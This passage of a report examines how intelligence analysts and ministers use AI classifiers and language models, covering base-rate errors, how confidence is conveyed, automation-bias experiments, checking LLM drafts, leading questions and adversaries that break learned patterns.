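| Two measures | Accuracy 80%; consistency high | The stricter setting, the balance between misses and false alarms, and the make-up of the test |
| One rating | Statistical confidence: high | Whether accuracy or consistency is the weaker point |
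| Assessment | A foreign state is "highly likely" to be running the network; moderate confidence | How much of the judgement rests on the classifier |

The classifier's flags would be less reliable if state-run networks were rarer than they were in the test. Half of the test networks were state-run, but suppose that only one in ten of the networks analysts now examine is. Of every 1,000 networks, the classifier would flag 80 of the 100 state-run ones and 180 of the 900 others, so only 80 of its 260 flags, or 31 per cent, would be correct. If the classifier were the only evidence, the right term would be "unlikely" instead of "highly likely". If the stricter setting had also flagged the network, the right term would be "likely", because 40 of that setting's 58 flags, or 69 per cent, would be correct.

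A careful analyst would do this calculation before choosing a term, and Hughes and colleagues make the analyst responsible for evaluating error rates. But ministers would read the same sentence whether or not anyone had done the calculation, and because the sentence is easy to understand, nothing would prompt them to ask.

A single rating also combines two kinds of error that matter differently for different decisions. A minister deciding whether to publicly accuse a foreign government needs to know how often the classifier raises false alarms, while officials deciding whether to stop looking for interference need to know how many state-run networks it misses. RAND's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* makes a related point with a mathematical model of systems that direct analysts to useful information. The value of such a system depends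 on how people use it as well as on its own properties, so no single rating can be right for every use.

There is still a good case for simplifying. Analysts already simplify intelligence from human sources, and one person interviewed for the Turing study thought that a report had "gone wrong" if reading it took any skill. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to the Covid-19 public inquiry that Prime Minister Boris Johnson struggled to understand key terms, statistics and charts during the pandemic. PHIA prefers words to numbers because an exact figure would make most judgements look more precise than they are. Even when a classifier produces an exact figure, an assessment that combines it with an informant's report and a diplomat's opinion does not.

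The confidence statement could still include the most important weakness. An analyst could write that confidence is only moderate because the developers tested the classifier on networks that were far more likely to be state-run than those in this election. A minister can understand this without technical training, and it is the fact most likely to change the decision.

Most interviewees thought that a final paper for ministers usually needed to state only that AI had played a part. If its role was minor, such as checking one source against another, mentioning it could distract ministers. One worry was that details about a tool would lead ministers to give it too much weight. In the exercise, however, officials were more suspicious when AI was involved. Not mentioning AI could therefore make them more willing to accept a paper's conclusions, even though those conclusions would be no more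 reliable.

### Layered reports, briefings and accreditation

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. Everyone would receive an assessment that a non-technical reader can understand, and those who wanted more could ask for details of the system's performance and limitations, perhaps in an annex. This would suit a group in which only a few people want to know how developers trained a model.

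An American experiment published by the National Intelligence University (2023) gives the idea some support. Experienced professionals were more accurate with an AI's help when they could choose how much explanation to receive. Participants also said they relied more on advice with fuller explanations, but their decisions showed that they didn't. Asking ministers whether an annex made them more willing to use AI might therefore give the wrong answer.

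The people who know least about AI are probably the least likely to open an optional annex. In the exercise, technical knowledge already determined who could take part in the discussion, and an annex that only some officials had read could widen that gap. Any limitation that could change the decision therefore belongs in the main text.

Briefings could help officials whom an annex would not reach. Hughes and colleagues propose basic training for decision-makers and their staff, and short, optional expert briefings just before meetings where an important decision depends on AI. The government's scientific advisers would contribute to these. One participant in the exercise would not have made a policy decision without such a discussion. Officials might stop needing the briefings as they became used to AI, though they would learn little about a particular classifier's errors from general familiarity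 with AI.

Hughes and colleagues also propose a two-part accreditation system. A central programme would check that AI systems meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of known biases. Each intelligence organisation would then use its own accredited process to decide whether a system suits a specific problem. The second part matters more for the election example. The classifier could pass a central check because of its test results, and only someone who knew how rare state-run networks were in the current material would spot the problem. Hospitals that test a sepsis model on their own patients do so for the same reason.

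Hughes and colleagues asked PHIA for standard wording for AI's limitations and a rule on when to tell ministers that analysts used AI. PHIA issued its standards and its explanation of uncertainty in March 2025, eleven months after the study, but neither mentions AI. Much of this work is secret, so other guidance may cover both requests, and public documents may not show whether briefings or accreditation have begun.

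Analysts still seem to need more training. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay on the profession in general, argues that most analysts who combine different kinds of intelligence already use information that AI has helped to collect or process, but that many don't understand the tools well enough to judge what they do. The essay draws on published reports and is not a survey, so it cannot show how many analysts have this problem or whether Britain's are better prepared than others.

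The essay proposes that analysts ask three sets of questions, about what the tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the present case, and whether its output is a description, a prediction, a classification or a cause. The second set would expose the fault in the election example, and none requires an analyst to write code. The essay also warns against leaving such questions to specialists, whose training may be too narrow and who may have an interest in making their tools seem valuable. This is a reason to be cautious about expert briefings, at least when the expert giving the briefing also built the system.

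### What analysts need from a system

Analysts need more detail than ministers because they have to defend what they write. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts from British Defence Intelligence about a memorable task. Four described recording their judgements and caveats with a trail back to the original reports. An analyst can include an AI's answer in that trail only if the system shows which reports the answer came from.

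The Turing Institute's 2022 study *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* examined analysts' needs. According to UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, the study found that explanations of machine learning tended to focus on mathematics. It recommended fitting them to the reader, because a data scientist, an analyst and an oversight body need to know different things. It also recommended that analysts help test prototypes and that developers build AI into the software analysts already use. CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* also advises fitting explanations to their audience, and adds that they should include relevant causes and let the user take part.

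Simplifying a system can make it less accessible to the experts who use it. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2023) describes a new version of one system that no longer showed the raw data. This angered users, who had relied on small signals in the data to notice what the AI had missed. Too much material can also discourage use. MITRE (2024) quotes a user who used the AI less because they spent hours a day searching reports for anything relevant. Dorton and Stanley suggest showing raw data only on request, an approach much like the layered reports proposed for ministers.

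In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper collected nine accounts from people in naval intelligence, each about an event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI system. Whether they could understand the system mattered in eight of the nine, including all five losses of trust, and its usefulness mattered in six. One person who collected signals intelligence had calibrated trust in a system because they knew it was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at identifying them, and they used it only for the first task. Dorton and Harper doubt that a commander would act on an analyst's findings if the analyst's only explanation was ".79", and they see no reason to accept the same from an AI.

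In the full study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), explainability and performance were the most prominent factors, and most incidents involved at least two factors. The interviews cover real work, unlike most experiments on trust. But people chose which events to describe and explained them afterwards, so the counts reflect what they remember as important. The study did not measure how often anyone followed the AI or whether they were right to.

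Better evidence is hard to get because of the problem of unknown outcomes and because, according to Dstl, there are often too few analysts available for a proper experiment. Dstl also reports that some analysts felt as if they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". A test of a system's accuracy would miss this complaint, which is about the work of using it.

An easy system may also weaken the skills that analysts need to check it. Hepenstal and colleagues found that analysts learn what is normal in their field by reading large numbers of reports. Software that extracted names and facts automatically would save them that reading but make them less able to notice anything unusual or missing. New analysts would be affected most, because they would never have built up that knowledge.

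### How colleagues shape trust

Other people's dealings with an AI can also change a user's trust in it. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) re-examined 30 incidents that American intelligence staff had described and found 27 cases of this.

| When | What affected the user's trust | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system | 10 |
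| Before use | How well other people had labelled or chosen the data | 7 |
| During use | Whether people who were not using the AI confirmed its output | 4 |
| During use | Colleagues no longer knew enough to notice its errors | 2 |
| During use | A technical expert was nearby to help | 1 |
| After use | Colleagues misused its output, or used it in ways the user could not see | 2 |
| After use | The user had no way to send feedback to the developers | 1 |

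Some of these are good reasons to change one's mind about a system. One participant lost trust after learning that the analysts who labelled the training data varied in skill and were not allowed to answer "I don't know". Both faults would make the model worse. Dorton acknowledges that such cases may be ordinary evidence of poor performance and have little to do with colleagues.

A recommendation from colleagues is weaker evidence. It played a part in two of the four naval accounts of gaining trust, and one analyst trusted a tool before using it because their new team already trusted it. Relying on colleagues is reasonable if someone on the team has checked the tool, but a whole team can come to trust a tool because each member assumes another has checked it.

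Independent confirmation is better, and the British officials wanted it. In one case, another intelligence unit confirmed that a threat identified by the AI was in the area. If that unit had used the same AI or the same intercepted message, its agreement would have added little, as when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray.

Colleagues can also become attached to an AI's answer before an analyst has checked it. One participant's team took a month or longer to work out the true figure, and by then other people had "latched on" to the AI's figure. The team then had to ask those people to tell their bosses they had been wrong. Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report of an imminent attack could influence ministers in a similar way, even if analysts later judged the risk to be lower.

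When an AI makes a mistake, the person who reports its output may get the blame. Dorton and Harper describe a junior sailor on an American aircraft carrier off Virginia who reported a dangerous aircraft or missile that could not have been there. The system automatically gave each contact the most dangerous identity it could not rule out, but the sailor did not know this and nothing on the screen explained it. The officer in charge nearly called the crew to battle stations, and afterwards lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section. They needed almost half the deployment to regain that trust, and in that time the officer might have hesitated over a real threat.

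## Conflicts between the factors: American intelligence analysts and language models

An analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) who uses a language model gets a page of reasoned prose, whereas the sailor who reported an impossible missile had only a label on a screen to go by. The page involves most of the nine factors at once, and a change that improves it on one factor can make it worse on another.

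### How American agencies use language models

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, revealed that the agency had used AI to write an intelligence report without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as possibly the first such report. Ellis expected every analytic platform at the agency to include "AI co-workers" within two years. *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a press account of these plans, lists among their tasks drafting key judgements, testing conclusions and spotting trends in information from abroad. Ellis said people would still make the key decisions.

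Two years earlier, many managers were more cautious. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a think-tank report, describes managers who doubted that the technology could add much to expert analysts' work and banned it or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. In an Associated Press interview that SecurityWeek republished, the CIA's technology chief also named summarising as the main use, because no analyst can read all the media the agency collects each day. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* discusses OSIRIS, a CIA tool that summarises public sources and answers questions through a chatbot.

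The armed forces use AI to speed up decisions too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. In the war against Iran, it reportedly cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes. Earlier, 20 people in an Army corps using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

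The argument for speed is that a warning is useless after the attack. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, proposes collecting, analyzing and delivering intelligence at the same time instead of one step after another. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying "We have to move fast."

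The main warning comes from Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, who argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that software which rewards speed and easy reading gradually makes deep understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely causes immediate errors. An agency that only counted mistakes might therefore miss the problem for years.

The journal's contributors give their own views, and officials describe tasks and plans more than results. Most of the evidence on how people respond to such tools comes from experiments, some with analysts or future officers.

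### A draft answer about an attack

Suppose Country A has moved troops towards its border with Country B. The White House asks whether A is preparing to attack within 30 days. An analyst has 300 relevant reports and a language model that can search them. In two minutes the model produces a one-page draft that calls an attack "likely", which under Directive 203 means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent.

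The draft relies on four pieces of evidence: an informant's report that A's army has ordered extra blood supplies, a social media photograph of a train carrying ammunition, satellite images of tanks, and a comparison with earlier build-ups. The analyst has until evening to accept, change or discard the draft.

### Showing sources without exposing them

A second analyst judging the report about blood supplies needs to know who provided it and how that person knew. The CIA's technology chief said in the interview that SecurityWeek republished that analysts must be able to explain the data they cite. But suppose only four officials in A saw the order. If the assessment included the order's date and was leaked, A's security service would have four suspects. Describing the informant as "a source with good access" is safer, but gives the reader almost nothing to check.

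Citing the model instead would not help, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day. Intel at the Edge, a podcast with CIA veterans, covers this problem and whether analysts can cite AI in their reports at all.

The model may also contain secrets, and privacy awareness is hard to achieve with a language model. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. If developers trained the CIA's model on informants' reports, someone without permission to read those reports might get a detail from them through the model, perhaps without realising it was secret.

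Developers can avoid much of this risk by keeping such reports out of the training data. The model can instead search the reports when someone asks a question, after other software checks which ones that person is allowed to read. But two analysts may then get different drafts. One who is allowed to read the informant's report sees "likely", while another sees "roughly even chance" and cannot check the first analyst's work. If they compare drafts, the difference suggests that a secret report exists.

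Better records involve a similar trade-off. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* proposes using AI to record each step of an analysis in a searchable log, including the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases of the sources. A reviewer could learn far more from this log than from a finished report, but so could a spy, because the log would bring together the agency's sources and its doubts about them.

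The unit that runs the informant should decide how much to reveal, because it knows how few people saw the order. It may also think too highly of its own informant, so a reviewer from outside the unit should read the full report and confirm that the informant saw the order and didn't just hear a rumour. Other readers would then have the reviewer's confirmation and a description that doesn't expose the informant.

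### Checking a draft takes the time it saved

If each of the 300 reports takes two minutes to read, the analyst needs ten hours to read them all. If the model's draft contains 40 factual claims, and it takes 12 minutes to find the report behind each claim and judge whether it supports the claim, checking the draft takes eight hours. The model has then saved the analyst less than two hours.

Skipping the checks is risky. If each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. Checking ten claims at random still leaves a large risk of missing errors. If two of the 40 are wrong, the chance that the ten include neither is (30 × 29) / (40 × 39), or about 56 per cent.

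The analyst would do better to check the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false. Checking six of these would take 72 minutes. But checking claims cannot reveal a report that the model left out, so someone also has to search for evidence that A is only holding an exercise.

Supporters of faster analysis accept that checking matters. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the speed of relevance* argues that agencies are now limited mainly by how well they choose what is important and apply judgement at speed, rather than by how much they can collect or analyse. AI could help with this if analysts spent the time it saved on checking, but not if managers responded to faster drafts by asking for more of them.

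The photograph of the train needs a different check, because it may be fake. In December 2025, Britain's Network Rail stopped trains after an AI-generated picture showed a bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Trains did not run again until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services were delayed. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and tests whether a short lesson helps people spot such fakes.

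Thirty-two American intelligence analysts each judged 40 images before a 30-minute lesson and about 40 more afterwards. During the lesson, an expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out faults such as impossible hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. One group judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse.

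Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, mainly because analysts recognised more real photographs as real. Their published estimates imply a smaller gain of a different kind. The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' improvements. Both groups had the lesson, so subtracting one improvement from the other cancels its effect and leaves the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. The lesson's effect is the average of the groups' improvements, shown in this table, which is calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

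| Correct judgements | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw set A first | 72% | 73% | 1 |
| Group that saw set B first | 68% | 78% | 10 |
| Average, all images | 70% | 75.5% | 5.5 |
| Average, real photographs | 64% | 67% | 3 |
| Average, AI-generated images | 77.5% | 85.5% | 8 |

The lesson therefore seems to have helped mostly with spotting fakes. A separate analysis in the paper, which does average the groups, fits this. Analysts became significantly better at telling real and fake images apart (*p* = 0.003). They also became slightly more likely to call images fake, but chance could explain that shift.

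If half of all such images are fake, a photograph that a trained analyst calls real is real about 82 per cent of the time, up from 74 per cent before the lesson. The improvement is useful, but not enough to support a warning of war. The researchers did not test whether it lasted, and the fakes came from 2024 image generators, so fakes from newer generators may lack the faults that the lesson covered. Looking for the train in a satellite image from the same day would be safer.

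Analysts can help judge whether a tool suits their work. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, carried out an expert evaluation with support from professional analysts at British, American and international agencies. Experts can identify problems that volunteers recruited online would miss. To learn whether a tool still saves time once its output has been checked, however, an agency would have to give the same questions to analysts with and without the tool and compare their hours and errors.

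The head of the analyst's office should set the minimum checks in advance, because an analyst with a deadline is tempted to skip them and the White House cannot see whether anyone did them. If the White House needs an answer within the hour, the office can send the draft with the unchecked claims marked.

### Fluent answers and unearned trust

The draft's conclusion could be wrong even if every factual claim in it is right. The draft reads like an experienced colleague's work, and the analyst can quickly see from it which reports matter. But the model writes just as smoothly when the evidence is weak. In the event-planning experiments, a ChatGPT plan with a missing step still raised people's confidence.

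A little experience with AI may make people more prone to automation bias. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

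Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

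These figures alone do not show over-reliance, because they combine right and wrong advice. Participants also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI score increased. Experience therefore seems to go with better choices about when to accept advice, although something else about people who know AI well could explain the link.

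In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as AI knowledge and practice scores. The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they count these mistakes as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

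Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would suggest that the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. That figure is doubtful. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the person, but its total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as rejecting the AI's advice.

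The cadets had training in AI and military decisions, which may be why they resisted wrong advice. But they took the test three years after the public did, and they were much better at the task in practice (77 per cent correct, against 52 for the public). The advice in both experiments was an identification without reasons, so neither experiment measured the effect of fluent explanations.

Telling analysts to be suspicious of AI would not be enough, because rejecting correct output can also cause deaths. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure, over-reliance, in 2003, when errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification and an established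 practice of leaving the system on automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Kahn and colleagues, who also examine failures in cars and airliners, recommend reducing over-reliance through training, design and procedures.

A separate testing team, not the analyst, should decide how much the agency relies on the model for each kind of task. The team can count the errors in the model's summaries by comparing them with the original reports, but there are too few impending attacks to measure the model's accuracy on them. The analyst could therefore use the summaries as far as their error rate allows, but should decide whether an attack is "likely" from the evidence rather than the draft.

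### Questions that return the analyst's own opinion

If an analyst who already suspects an attack asks the model, "Why is A preparing to attack?", the model will probably find reasons. A leading question works like the planted hints that models often followed without mentioning. The analyst may then mistake their own opinion, repeated by the model, for independent support. A longer conversation doesn't solve this, since people who could chat freely with GPT-4 about loan applications were especially bad at resisting its mistakes.

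Bayes' rule shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, or odds of 0.43. The table uses invented figures for how often the model would answer "attack".

| Question | If an attack is coming | If it is not | Likelihood ratio | Analyst's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is A preparing to do?" | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 60% |
| "Why is A preparing to attack?" | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 33% |

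Even if the two answers are identical, the answer to the neutral question is much stronger evidence. An analyst who gave them equal weight would arrive at an estimate of 60 per cent when the correct figure was 33.

The model's tendency to follow a suggestion can also be useful. The analyst can start a new conversation, without revealing their own opinion, and ask for the strongest case that A is only holding an exercise. They can also ask which missing evidence would best distinguish the two explanations. If the model argues equally well for both, its fluency is no reason to prefer either, and the analyst has to compare the reports behind each case. A second model is another possible check, but it may make the same mistakes if its training text was similar.

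An analyst may have a personal reason to avoid such challenges. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, showed 157 people a simulated meeting in which a human adviser helped them choose university courses. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid choice. The adviser then corrected the mistake alone, asked an AI to check, or received a warning from an AI monitoring the conversation. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use the adviser again.

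| Who caught the mistake | No mistake | Corrected mistake | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI, when the adviser asked it | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Mistakes clearly reduced trust in the adviser, but catching them did not increase trust in the AI. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored automatically, but each version had fewer than 30 participants, and chance could explain the differences between the rows. The AI was always right, so participants had little reason to change their opinion of it. Officials who have worked with an analyst for years may be more forgiving.

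If officials do react this way, an analyst who shows them that a model corrected the first draft will lose some of their trust, and would then have a motive not to ask for the correction. Offices can reduce this problem by making a model's challenge to the draft a routine step before officials see the assessment. They should not hide changes to a judgement that officials have already read. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain those changes.

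A reviewer who does not know the analyst's opinion should choose the questions for this challenge. The analyst can still question the model freely while exploring the subject, but the office should record these exchanges so the reviewer can see which answers came from leading questions.

### An adversary that knows what analysts look for

The draft relies most on the past when it compares this build-up with earlier ones. Suppose that one in ten earlier build-ups ended in an attack, and that armies had ordered extra blood before 80 per cent of attacks but only 10 per cent of exercises. Such an order is then eight times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. It raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, which is a 47 per cent chance.

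That calculation fails if A's generals know that foreign analysts watch for blood orders. They could order blood before exercises as often as before attacks, so that an order would no longer raise the chance of an attack above 10 per cent. They could also attack without ordering extra blood. Egypt repeatedly moved troops to the Suez Canal for exercises before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. A model trained on the earlier exercises could have made the same mistake.

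An adversary can deliberately break a pattern that a model has learned, whereas doctors would have broken the pneumonia model's pattern unintentionally, by acting on it. Training on more records from before the change would only increase the model's confidence in the old pattern. A new kind of attack poses the same problem as the storms missing from a weather model's training data, with the added difficulty that attackers try to avoid detection.

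A language model can still help by suggesting how A might attack without the usual signs, and what would still be visible under each plan. Analysts can then look for signs that are expensive to fake, such as keeping thousands of reservists away from their jobs for weeks. Human sources may also know about a decision before it produces any pattern. Martin's *ai and expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes recruiting people with access to foreign decision-making as one way agencies observe what policymakers cannot see for themselves. But informants can lie too, so the analyst still needs other evidence.

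Policymakers should decide how much risk of a false alarm to accept, because how much harm an alarm or a surprise attack would do is a political and military question. Suppose putting B's forces on alert causes 1 unit of loss, and being ready would prevent 8 units of loss if A attacked. An alert is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

The alert is clearly justified at 47 per cent but not at 10 per cent. If there is an even chance that A has changed its habits, extra blood orders come before 45 per cent of exercises on average. The order is then only about 1.8 times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, and the chance of an attack is about 16 per cent, just enough for an alert. The analyst should give policymakers all three figures and explain that the choice between them depends on whether A knows what the agency is watching for.
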